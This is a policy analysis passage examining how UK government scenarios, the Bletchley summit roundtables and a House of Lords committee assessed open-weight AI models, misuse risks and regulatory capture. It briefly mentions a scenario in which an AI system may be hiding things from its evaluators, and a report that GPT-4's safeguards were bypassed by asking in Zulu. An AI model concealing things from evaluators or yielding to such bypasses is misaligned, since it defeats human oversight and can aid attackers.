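|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The two open scenarios have the same access score, so access alone cannot explain why terrorists pursue biological weapons in only one of them. The scenarios differ most in capability. In GO-Science's account, moderately capable open systems lead to fraud and impersonation, while highly capable ones lead to severe cyber-attacks and then to attempts at biological weapons.

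Limiting access does not remove danger either. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company keeps the weights of an extremely capable system secret, and evaluators still cannot tell whether the system is hiding things from them. In "AI disrupts the workforce", a few large firms control access tightly, and people suffer from unemployment and biased decisions.

### What the scenarios can and cannot show

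A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, and officials can use it to test a policy. For example, if ministers required a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, the rule would suit a world in which a few firms train enormous models. It could miss the dangerous systems in the "Unpredictable advanced AI" scenario, because their makers need less computing power. Officials can learn this without knowing whether the scenario will happen.

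The GO-Science scenarios do not show how likely an open-model future is. Two of the five include open models, but this does not imply a 40% chance. GO-Science described the scenarios as plausible and said that they were not predictions, and it again declined to estimate likelihoods in the 2026 edition. It left out new government interventions so that officials could add their own, and it deliberately included no largely benign scenario.

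How GO-Science selected the scenarios also affects what they appear to imply about openness. It defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. It removed those it considered implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

In the five remaining scenarios, openness always comes with poor safety. The two that score 5 for access score 1 or 2 for safety, and the three that score 1 for access score 4 or 5 for safety. This pattern reflects the combinations that GO-Science and its experts chose, and is not evidence that openness makes AI unsafe. They included no scenario in which open models are safe or tightly controlled models have poor safety, so officials cannot use the set to separate the effect of openness from the effect of weak safety measures. Supporters of open release would want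 a scenario with safe open models, because they expect outside scrutiny to make models safer.

The order of events in "Unpredictable advanced AI" needs the same caution. Cyber-attacks come before attempts at biological weapons because the story was written that way. There were probably good reasons for this, since making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and hacking requires only a computer, but the story does not test them. GO-Science also listed Annex B among its sources on present risks, so any resemblance between the two papers is not fully independent support.

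Another weakness was that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit. GO-Science acknowledged this and said it might have missed some evidence or perspectives. It presented openness as a choice for policymakers, who would have to weigh faster innovation, wider scrutiny and a less concentrated market against the risk of letting anyone adapt a powerful system. It thought that if highly capable open systems did emerge, laws might have to cover anyone who developed or used them, as well as their original creators.

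In the 2026 edition, open models matter most in a new scenario called "Open Frontier". AI progress has slowed by 2030, but AI still causes significant disruption, and security measures struggle to contain many of the harms. Unlike the most dangerous open-model scenario from 2023, this one does not depend on a sudden technical breakthrough. In "Slow Burn", another scenario with slow progress, security measures contain most harms. But "Slow Burn" also has less adoption and more international cooperation than "Open Frontier", so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of openness.

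### Open models at the Bletchley roundtables

Open models came up again at the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries of the eight roundtables held on the first day. The government discussed the points with the chairs and published them as host of the summit, not as its own policy. The summaries do not record who held which view or how many people agreed, so they show what participants discussed but not how strongly they supported it.

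The clearest statement on open models came from a roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants recognised that open models help transparency and research, but stressed that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. They thought this "merits particular concern" about misuse, though they did not name a particular kind, and called for an open discussion of the risks and benefits.

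In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Zeng recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from the free operating systems Linux and BSD, and said that people working on large models now had to ask whether "the paradigm for open source can continue". Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, had asked for the open-source community to have a larger role in the government's plans, but ITPro judged that the case for open innovation had not prevailed at the summit.

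Two other groups mentioned the subject briefly. The roundtable on international action noted that open-source models can spread quickly between countries. In GO-Science's first scenario, governments also find it hard to hold open-source developers to account across borders. Scientists under Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted open and closed release discussed, "but not too heatedly", and said that model size matters to that discussion. Their comment implies that one rule need not apply to every open model, though size is only a rough guide to a model's danger.

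The roundtable on misuse, which covered biological and cyber risks, produced no comment on open models. According to the UK government, its participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, and the summary includes biological and chemical weapons design among its examples. This went further than *Frontier AI*, in which the government had written a week earlier that nobody yet knew whether such models helped more with biology than a web search did. Some participants may have seen unpublished tests, but the summary gives no evidence for their conclusion.

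A roundtable on national policy was due to discuss how governments should approach open-source models. Its published summary covers regulation, safety institutes, international cooperation and education, but not open source.

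## Parliamentary evidence on harms: the Lords committee's view of risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry before the Bletchley summit and reported three months after it, so it could use the government's October papers as evidence. It could also question experts in public, which the government had not done when preparing those papers. The committee set out its view of risk in Chapter 5 of *Large language models and generative AI*.

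### How the committee gathered evidence

The committee took written evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, and held its first public hearing on 12 September. It asked what the greatest risks would be over the next three years and what would happen if open-source models proliferated. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, also wrote to ten regulators, whose letters appear in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was its specialist adviser.

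The three-year horizon is twice the 18 months in Annex B. It runs to about February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the committee's forecasts were right.

Of the 41 people who gave oral evidence, at least 17 worked for private firms, including Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, Stability AI and Hugging Face. Most of the others were academics, regulators or officials. Many publishers, authors' societies and music companies sent written evidence, because the inquiry also covered copyright. The witness list includes no biosecurity organisation, police force or child-protection charity. For biological weapons and abuse imagery, the committee relied mainly on published reports rather than evidence from witnesses.

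### A scale for deaths and money

The committee found little consistency in how other bodies described AI risk. It therefore borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the most serious emergencies the UK could face.

| Level | Economic damage in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
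| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected the near-term security harms to be minor to moderate. It concluded that language models would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper, and would not at first create new kinds of crime. Annex B had given much the same assessment, but the committee cited it in support, so the two assessments are not independent.

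The scale suits terrorism and hacking, which cause deaths and financial losses, but it has no column for child abuse or lost confidence in an election. The committee rated both harms on the scale anyway, without explaining how. Its low rating of abuse imagery therefore does not show that it thought the harm unimportant, and it asked the government to act faster on it.

### The near-term harms

The committee expected models to help cyber-attackers with phishing, fraudulent websites and cloned voices that get past security checks. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told it that models made attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, but did not give them game-changing new abilities. His moderate view is more credible because a security company has little reason to play down the threat.

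The committee thought that even moderate gains could prove costly against badly prepared organisations. Its example was the 2017 WannaCry attack, which affected 30% of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million, a loss that counts as "limited" on the committee's scale. Hackers did this damage without a language model, so the example does not show how much a model would add.

The committee treated terrorism separately, citing a Europol report on the usefulness of language models for terrorism and propaganda. It expected extremists to use the models to translate propaganda and to get instructions for attacks. It also thought people might fine-tune open models on archives of propaganda and manuals. As a precedent, it described how Meta's LLaMA model leaked on the online forum 4chan, where users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded take-down notices.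 The case shows how little control a developer has once others hold the weights, but it involved a leak rather than a planned release, and hate speech rather than an attack.

The committee noted for scale that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, about five a year. Its "reasonable worst case" was a rise in attacks that investigators could attribute directly to propaganda or weapon-building instructions from a language model.

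The evidence on synthetic child sexual abuse material differed because people were already committing the crime with AI. The committee cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, which had warned that offenders could download legal software and make illegal images offline "with no opportunity for detection". The committee expected more abuse imagery to circulate, grooming and coercion to increase, and police to find it harder to identify real victims. In its worst case, the volume of material would overwhelm law enforcement.

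The committee's figures give little idea of the size of the problem, though. The committee reported about 255,000 webpages of abuse material of all kinds in the previous year and said that AI images were a small proportion, without saying how small. It also quoted a Stanford prediction that realistic images would become much easier to generate within a year, but the quoted words are about "adult images". The charity's report that offenders were already making AI abuse images is better evidence.

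Disinformation drew the most testimony. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said she was "extremely worried" about it. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute and Phil Blunsom of Cohere, which builds language models, also named it a leading concern. The committee's worst case was interference that undermined confidence in a national election and led to a long dispute about the result.

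Lyric Jain runs Logically, a company that sells services against disinformation. He estimated that Russia's campaign against the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000. That is a 10,000-fold fall, but the $1,000 covers only producing the content, while the $10 million covers a whole campaign, which also needs accounts, staff and an audience. The committee did not say how much of the $10 million had gone on writing.

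Jain also said that models' safeguards stopped only 15% of prompts asking for disinformation. The committee did not say which models he meant. If he meant hosted models, someone who downloads an open model to escape their safeguards gains fairly little, because most such prompts already get through. The committee made a similar point about safeguards in general, citing, among other sources, a news report that GPT-4, a closed model, had given advice on terrorist attacks when asked in Zulu.

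The committee asked the government to expand its existing work on all four harms, with particular attention to disinformation before the coming elections. It had already written to ask whether the government was doing this. The government listed its programmes but declined to give details on whether it was expanding them.

### Catastrophic risk and the place of biology

The committee gave two thresholds for catastrophe. In the executive summary, a catastrophe means more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. In Chapter 5, it might involve more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" over £10 billion in damage. A cyber-attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic only under the second.

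The committee described three of the most plausible routes to such an event, starting with biological or chemical release, but did not rank them. It wrote that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them, and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. But an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. The committee expected these abilities to appeal to hostile states as well as terrorists, whereas Annex B had excluded military uses.

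The biology entry cites a 2023 paper by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, the ChemCrow study, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report, but no witness. The claim about pathogens concerns the answers a chatbot can give and doesn't compare them with the results of a web search. *Frontier AI* had already identified this gap.

The second route was new hacking tools built on models fine-tuned for hacking, which would act partly on their own and improve themselves. The committee cited research suggesting that such tools did not yet exist. Some of its evidence on this route was poor, including a forum post about a possible breakthrough at OpenAI. The third route was the accidental failure of a model connected to water, gas, electricity or military systems. Engineers might struggle to repair the fault because they cannot easily trace how a language model reaches its answers.

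The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", but that nobody could rule them out as new capabilities emerged and open access models spread. It gave no percentage, and "not likely" is not on the probability yardstick, so the phrase could mean anything from 1% to nearly 50%.

McLean told the committee that catastrophes of this kind, unlike pandemics, have no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and the signs to look for. The lack of agreed warning signs also weakens the committee's own forecast, because it is hard to be confident that a danger is distant without knowing what signs would precede it.

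The committee was more dismissive of existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life. It called wider concern about this risk "exaggerated" and said such concern must not distract the government from more immediate problems. Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were "a piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence. He could not say with certainty that solving the rest would take more than 20 years.

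The committee's statements about likelihood are inconsistent if read using the probability yardstick. It called existential risk a "remote chance", which means 5% at most, but it also thought it "highly likely" (80 to 90%) that such risks would not materialise within the next decade, which leaves a 10 to 20% chance that they would. The committee also called the concern exaggerated, which is hard to reconcile with a chance that high, so it probably used these phrases in their everyday sense.

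### The uncontrolled spread of open models

Chapter 5 has a separate passage on "uncontrollable proliferation". The committee saw a clear trend towards faster release and customisation of increasingly capable open access models. It noted that developers could train some of them in six hours for a few hundred dollars. These figures probably refer to fine-tuning an existing model, not pre-training a new one.

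The committee heard "widespread concern" that malicious people would exploit open models, or that safety defects would spread to the businesses and customers who used them. But its footnote cites only five sources: Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce; the British Copyright Council; the founder of a small company; Google DeepMind, which competes with open models; and a magazine article about protests against Meta. These sources show that some people were worried, but not that most witnesses were.

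The committee noted that nobody can recall published weights and described other practical obstacles to controlling them. There was no central registry for tracing where a released model came from, and methods of marking models so that they could be tracked were at an early stage. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that many models would be hosted overseas, where British regulators could not easily reach them. The committee also acknowledged that outsiders could improve the security of open models, and that hackers, spies or disgruntled employees could leak closed ones.

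The Lords committee concluded that highly capable open models posed a "credible security risk", but that a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways to identify and track released models, to standardise their documentation, and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

The passage on proliferation mentions misuse and malfunction, but none of the four harms. The entries on individual harms link them to proliferation, though unevenly.

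| Harm | Committee's rating | Link to open models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks with existing methods | Minor to moderate | None specific |
| Terrorism | Minor to moderate | Fine-tuning for propaganda and instructions; the LLaMA leak |
| Synthetic child sexual abuse material | Minor to moderate | Downloaded software used offline |
| Disinformation | Minor to moderate | None specific |
| Biological or chemical release | Catastrophic | None in the entry itself |
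| Destructive cyber tools | Catastrophic | Further fine-tuning, without naming open models |
| Infrastructure failure | Catastrophic | None specific |

Biology was therefore one example among several. It is connected with openness only by the general remark that catastrophic risks of every kind become harder to rule out as open models spread. The committee's conclusion about proliferation depends on lost control and on misuse in general, so it could have been the same if Chapter 5 had left biology out. But the case would have been much weaker without any of the catastrophic risks, because the remaining harms would all be moderate at worst.

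The strongest link between openness and a harm that had already happened was abuse imagery. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September, Hogarth described the "irreversible proliferation" of open systems and gave the example of open-source image generators that malicious people had fine-tuned to make child sexual abuse material. He mentioned biology only as an analogy to argue that some technologies need restrictions, saying that scientists conduct gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) in secure laboratories, not in the open. He was not predicting that open models would lead to a biological attack.

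### What the testimony could establish

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, speaking at the same hearing, sorted the risks into three kinds. The first was the use of an unreliable model in a sensitive setting, such as financial advice, where he wanted regulators to set minimum standards. The second was that the largest models might develop dangerous new abilities, such as synthesising a harmful biological molecule. He thought developers should have to evaluate these models before releasing them.

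Brooks called the third kind, deliberate misuse, a "complex middle ground". It included unsafe images, disinformation and the search for software flaws. He saw no single solution, but wanted precautions at several stages, including fine-tuning before release, filters in applications and labels on AI-generated content. The distinction is useful because a test before release might reveal that a model can provide dangerous information about pathogens, whereas an image generator that passes its tests can still be fine-tuned to make abuse images. But labels and filters do little against private users, as Hogarth's example implied.

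Brooks also had an interest in the answer, because his company released Stable Diffusion openly. He told the committee that models could be both open and safe. Google DeepMind, which had most to gain from restrictions on open rivals, warned that users could circumvent any safeguard on an openly available model. Either claim may be true, but neither company was neutral. The committee recognised that organisations might exaggerate or play down risks to suit themselves, and discussed conflicts of interest further in its chapter on market power.

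Testimony is better evidence when witnesses speak against their own interest, as Anley did, or admit ignorance. McLean's statement about warning signs is among the most reliable findings in Chapter 5, because the government's chief scientist should know of any that had been agreed. OpenAI also admitted in written evidence that scientific measurement of the risks from frontier systems was "still nascent".

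When the committee asked at its hearings about the next three years, Innes named mass disinformation, effects on the labour market and large-scale cyber-attacks as the risks that worried her most. She did not include biological weapons, but the committee chose its witnesses, and biosecurity specialists might have given a different list.

None of this evidence measures uplift. The committee cited no experiment on any of the harms that compared people using an open model with people using a closed model or a search engine. Even Jain's disinformation figures cover costs and refusals, not how many voters changed their minds.

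### The government's reply on risk

The UK Government published its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) on 2 May 2024, with a covering letter from the science secretary, Donelan (2024). The government answered the 14 findings on risk together. It agreed that both open and closed models could pose risks, and said that it took catastrophic risks very seriously.

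The committee asked the government to publish a classification of AI risks and a risk register, preferably in line with the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified assessment of threats. The government replied that a new team, the Central AI Risk Function, was already developing and running a register that covered both immediate and catastrophic risks. The team was working with the Cabinet Office to keep the register consistent with the security assessment. But the government did not promise to publish the register, so outsiders still could not compare the government's ranking of the harms with the committee's.

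The reply divided the harms between the AI Safety Institute and the Home Office. The institute would begin by testing models for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control and harms to society. The Home Office was responsible for tackling child sexual abuse, fraud and terrorism and for election security, and was working with industry to detect AI-generated material and watermark deepfakes.

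The government's answer on risk did not address the request for warning signs of catastrophe. It also did not mention tracking released models, standardising their documentation or reviewing whether developers could safely publish weights. In a further letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) told Stowell that the AI Safety Institute would "also consider open-source systems", but did not commit the institute to the review the committee had requested.

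By February 2025, a new government had renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), Donelan's successor, said it focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

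## Parliamentary evidence on market power: open models and regulatory capture

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee treated the spread of open models as a security problem in Chapter 5 of its report, and in Chapter 3 it asked which companies would benefit if the government restricted them. Several witnesses warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, or some of them, instead of the public. The committee considered whether ministers should favour open or closed developers, and how they could avoid doing so by accident.

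### What the witnesses wanted

Microsoft and Google said in written evidence that they generally supported open technology, but that publishing powerful language models created security risks serious enough to need more guardrails. Both companies had invested in closed models. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Google owned Google DeepMind and had a relationship with Anthropic. In Chapter 3, the committee did not say which harms the companies had in mind.

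The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard the competition case for open models at its first hearing, from a panel that included Ben Brooks of Stability AI and Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. Brooks said that weak competition policy had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and he feared governments would repeat the mistake with AI. Lawrence recalled that open-source software had allowed Google, then a young company, to compete with Microsoft. He thought large technology companies now preferred closed systems because they did not want newcomers to disrupt them in turn.

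A weakness in Lawrence's comparison is that volunteers can write good software in their spare time but cannot pre-train a leading language model that way. The research group EPOCH told the committee that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. Small firms that build on the most capable open models therefore depend on a wealthy company, such as Meta, continuing to give its weights away.

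At a later hearing, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned a panel about open and closed models. Baroness Stowell, the chair, said she hoped to understand why supporters of open source were worried about new safety and testing requirements. Two of the four witnesses, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, worked for organisations that promote open models, and none worked for a leading closed developer. Solaiman said openness made models more transparent and let a wider community improve them.

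Getty Images, which licenses photographs, warned against "gaps in the fabric of regulations" that would exempt open models from duties other models had to meet. Its main concern was probably copyright, not security. OpenUK, an industry body that said it represented "the business of Open Technology", told the committee in *Written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024) that open technologies differ as much as cars and lorries do, so regulation should distinguish between them.

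The committee accepted part of each case. It thought releasing models without guardrails could be dangerous, but that a market dominated by closed models would leave customers too dependent on a few suppliers and exposed to the same failures. It cited the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, which wanted both open and closed models at the frontier.

The committee also thought the structure of the British industry favoured a mixture of open and closed models. The UK had about 3,170 AI companies, of which 88% were micro or small businesses and only a small proportion were likely to build language models. Most British firms would therefore gain from open models as customers, through lower prices and a wider choice of models to adapt. A restriction on publishing weights could hurt them even if it applied only to a few large developers abroad.

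### Frozen models and low-risk providers

Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, told the committee that there were "innovation arguments both ways". If open models could be frozen at their present level, he said, "we would be very much in favour of it". He worried that the next generation would give malicious people more dangerous abilities.

Camrose had no objection to the open models that people could already download, and he did not propose withdrawing them. But ministers could not keep open models at their current level, because developers would release stronger ones and users would continue to adapt the old ones. In practice, his position would mean a limit on ability, above which developers could not publish weights without further precautions. He did not suggest where the limit should be or how to measure it.

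The committee recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective and work with the CMA to closely monitor competition in foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt for many uses. It did not want ministers to favour either open or closed models, but it asked them to ensure that regulation did not stifle "low-risk open access model providers".

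It did not define "low-risk" either. It was worried about highly capable open models in Chapter 5, so it probably meant providers whose models were well behind the frontier. An exemption based on general ability would have the same weakness as the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier models, because a provider could be low-risk for one harm and high-risk for another. For example, an image generator well behind the frontier can still produce abuse imagery.

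### How capture would happen

The committee thought lobbying could lead to capture, but was also concerned about a less deliberate route, which has four steps:

1. Officials lack the technical knowledge to judge advanced AI for themselves.
2. They come to rely on a small pool of experts from private companies.
3. Those experts concentrate on catastrophic risk, and officials who hear little disagreement adopt the same view. The committee called this groupthink.
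4. Officials write rules that suit the large companies and make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

The committee described the danger as "inadvertent regulatory capture" because it can arise even when company experts sincerely believe their warnings and officials sincerely want to protect the public.

There is good evidence that officials needed outside help. Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce and Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, both told the committee that the government needed closer links with industry. The committee also wanted such links, including secondments. Its example of private money reaching policymakers came from the United States, where technology companies were reportedly funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI.

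The committee cited two press articles in Chapter 3 for the claim that catastrophic risk dominated the debate. The timeline in Chapter 4 is better evidence. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce to build British capabilities in foundation models. In July it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it on the growth and use of AI. In September it renamed the taskforce to emphasise risk at the frontier and closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute, and its work on public-sector use of AI had moved elsewhere.

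Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had pivoted into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute, which promotes wider access to data, said large technology companies had largely shaped the narrow view of risk on the Bletchley agenda. Camrose replied that the government had closed the two advisory bodies to become more agile, and McLean thought the government's work was still balanced even though its rhetoric had changed. The timeline shows that priorities changed, but not that companies caused the change. Officials had just watched chatbots improve very quickly, which could have alarmed them without any lobbying.

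The last step in the committee's argument has the weakest support. The committee named no British rule that had kept a competitor out, and in February 2024 the government was still relying on voluntary commitments from leading developers. Its conclusion that the risk of capture was "real and growing" was therefore a forecast based on the government's growing dependence on industry.

But such a rule is easy to imagine. If every new model needed a $3 million safety test, the test would add at most 0.5% to the cost of a model within EPOCH's estimated range, but would double the cost of a smaller model that took $3 million to develop. A duty to withdraw dangerous models would affect developers even more unequally, because an open developer could not comply however much it spent.

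The committee itself recommended mandatory safety tests and take-down requirements, so it did not consider every safety rule a form of capture. It wanted the tests to apply to "high-risk high-impact" models, which would spare most small firms. An open developer at the frontier would still struggle to comply with a take-down order, and the committee did not resolve this conflict between its chapters on competition and risk.

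Its main remedy was better procedure. It asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the regulators to train officials, measure how new policies affected competition, publish proposed technical standards for consultation, and use red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a proposal to find its faults. It also asked the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the AI Safety Institute alongside security specialists.

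### Catastrophic risk, but not biology by name

In its paragraphs on regulatory capture and conflicts of interest, the committee referred to "catastrophic risk" in general and did not single out biological weapons. The critics it quoted were no more specific. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, complained of "speculative claims of AI risk", and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, referred to "far-off, improbable risks".

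The committee discussed biological release separately, in Chapter 5. It treated such a release as a plausible route to catastrophe and did not suggest that companies had exaggerated the danger to hurt open competitors. Some of the people worried about regulatory capture may well have had biology in mind, since it is a standard example of catastrophic risk, but the committee did not say that companies use fears of bioweapons to suppress open models.

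The committee complained about policymakers' focus, and reported critics who thought talk of catastrophe distracted from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable models. That list omits disinformation and abuse imagery, although both are also immediate problems and the committee asked for faster action on them in Chapter 5.

### Interests on both sides

Google DeepMind's warning about removable safeguards served its own commercial interests, but Tse and colleagues, whose co-authors included staff at an open-model developer, made much the same point in 2026. Because people with opposite interests agree on this technical fact, Google DeepMind's commercial motive is not a good reason to doubt it.

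A commercial interest is a better reason to scrutinise the proposed solution than to dismiss the warning. Even if users can strip safeguards from open models, it does not follow that the government should license developers, or that a licence should cost a start-up as much as Google. Officials could accept the warning and still ask whether a rule confined to the most capable models would reduce the danger as much. The committee proposed checks on new policies for roughly this purpose.

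Many of the critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that large AI companies might form a "government-protected cartel", makes money when young technology companies grow. OpenUK's members would benefit from light rules on open technology. The committee cited only four sources for the "mounting concern" about regulatory capture that it had encountered: Andreessen Horowitz, OpenUK, Lawrence and a company called Nquiring Minds.

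Lawrence was probably the most independent of the four, because his warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" did not help DeepMind, whose name his professorship carries. The committee quoted no reply from the large closed developers in its passage on capture, but it cited a Bloomberg article in a footnote. According to the headline, Google DeepMind's chief had called such criticisms from Meta preposterous.

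Some open developers are also large companies. Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted open science, while Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the rival Frontier Model Forum. The committee noted in its summary that both open and closed developers were seeking rules that suited them. An exemption for open models could therefore also result from regulatory capture, particularly if Meta were its main beneficiary, so Getty's warning about exemptions deserved more than the single sentence it received in the report.

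Some supporters of the report described it as more hostile to safety policy than it was. A note on Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* said the committee had called on the government to reject "the safety panic + regulatory capture". Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who gave evidence to the inquiry, founded the firm behind that page. The committee had criticised the government's narrow focus on safety, but it had also asked for mandatory safety tests. Stowell was more even-handed at OpenUK's conference the week after publication. Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* reported her as saying that the government must not take sides between open and closed technology.

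### Hogarth's investments

The committee discussed conflicts of interest separately, using Hogarth's appointment as its example. He and his investment platform had invested substantial sums in businesses connected with the policy area he was to lead. DSIT said he had agreed to a series of measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or related safety tools.

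UK Parliament lists two letters on the matter from Stowell to Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, in September and November 2023, and a reply from Munby between them. The committee also questioned Hogarth in public and met Munby in private. It said there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy, and it praised him for accepting a financial loss to enter public service.

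The committee criticised the process because the public could not follow it. DSIT had published too little about the measures agreed with Hogarth and had set no deadline for confirming that he had completed them. The committee recommended that the government publish more about how it handled the conflicts of interest of people in prominent AI roles, and confirm within six months of each appointment that the agreed measures were complete.

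### The government's reply on competition and capture

The government's May 2024 response dealt with all the recommendations in Chapter 3 in a few paragraphs. The table shows how far the government accepted them and what had changed by November.

| Recommendation | Government response, 2 May 2024 | Position by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit objective of AI policy | Support for a competitive market, but no new objective | Ministers said competition was already a core aim of digital regulation |
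| Keep foundation models under review with the CMA | Promise to continue working closely with it | New competition law passed, with powers due by January 2025 |
| Strengthen governance against capture and groupthink | No new measures | No new measures announced |
| Publish how senior appointees resolve conflicts of interest | Research staff at the AI Safety Institute must declare conflicts | DSIT had published the conflicts of key senior figures |

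In the response, Donelan's department agreed that open-source AI would be important to competition and innovation. It also wanted to reduce the risks of openly releasing the most powerful models, and promised that any rules for highly capable models would be targeted and would minimise harm to valuable open-source work. This position was close to the committee's, and neither body clearly defined which models were powerful enough to count.

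The government's answer on regulatory capture mentioned only its policy on conflicts of interest. This was a narrow answer, because an official with no shares in any AI company can still depend too heavily on advice from one. Stowell made this objection in her letter to Donelan of 2 May. She was "disappointed" that the government had made no public commitment to stronger governance, and said that it needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She repeated the call for a competition objective, and wanted officials to apply it when designing and reviewing policies and standards.

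She criticised the government more harshly on copyright, and Parliament's press office gave that criticism more attention. The House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* mentions competition in its headline but quotes only the letter's passages on copyright. Computer Weekly did report her complaint about regulatory capture.

Donelan replied on 16 May that promoting competition was already one of the core objectives of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. She also restated the government's commitment to promoting open-source AI "where it is safe to do so". Officials were consulting OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub, so they were hearing from the open side as well. (GitHub, which hosts open-source software, belongs to Microsoft.)

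Donelan responded to the concern about regulatory capture by saying that the government had brought technical expertise in-house without compromising its impartiality. This partly addressed the committee's concern, since officials who can test a model themselves depend less on its developer's claims. But she also said that the AI Safety Institute had recruited researchers and engineers with experience at leading AI companies. These recruits may be the best qualified and may be independent of their former employers, but they could still bring those companies' assumptions about risk with them. The committee wanted outsiders to challenge this sort of groupthink.

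She added that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. But she expected it to provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach, so its view of which risks mattered could influence the rules. In its response, the government had promised to recruit experts on the social effects of AI. This was probably its most useful step against groupthink, although the response did not present it that way.

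### The Lords debate of November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, four months after Labour came to power. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell urged the new government to avoid policies that would limit open-source development or exclude smaller innovators. She wanted safety tests to apply only to the largest and riskiest models. She was also worried by a suggestion from Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, that technology companies should be treated like nation states.

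In the same speech she asked for better early warning of catastrophic risks, such as biological attacks. She evidently saw no contradiction between taking those risks seriously and guarding against regulatory capture.

Stowell also said that committee members visiting San Francisco had heard about efforts to legislate for frontier models in California, which worried both large technology companies and small start-ups. This complicates the capture argument, because if safety laws reliably protected the largest companies, those companies should have welcomed the Californian efforts. Some may have objected only to particular details or preferred a different kind of rule, but they clearly did not think all safety regulation would benefit them.

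Lord Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, warned that large companies might lobby for rules that imposed costs on others. He asked for the government's current thinking on open and closed models and whom it was consulting. Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered many of the questions in the debate but not these, and he didn't mention open models or regulatory capture. On competition, he pointed to the new Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which gave the CMA more tools to deal with dominant firms.

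He did promise binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. The law would apply only to future systems and would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. Existing regulators would continue to oversee AI use in their own sectors. But he called the voluntary arrangement for safety testing "the correct one" and did not explain how the new requirements would change it.

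A law this narrow would meet most of the committee's concerns about competition, because few start-ups would fall under it. It would probably cover open developers only if they build frontier models. It would not cover the makers of small image generators, so it would do little about abuse imagery.

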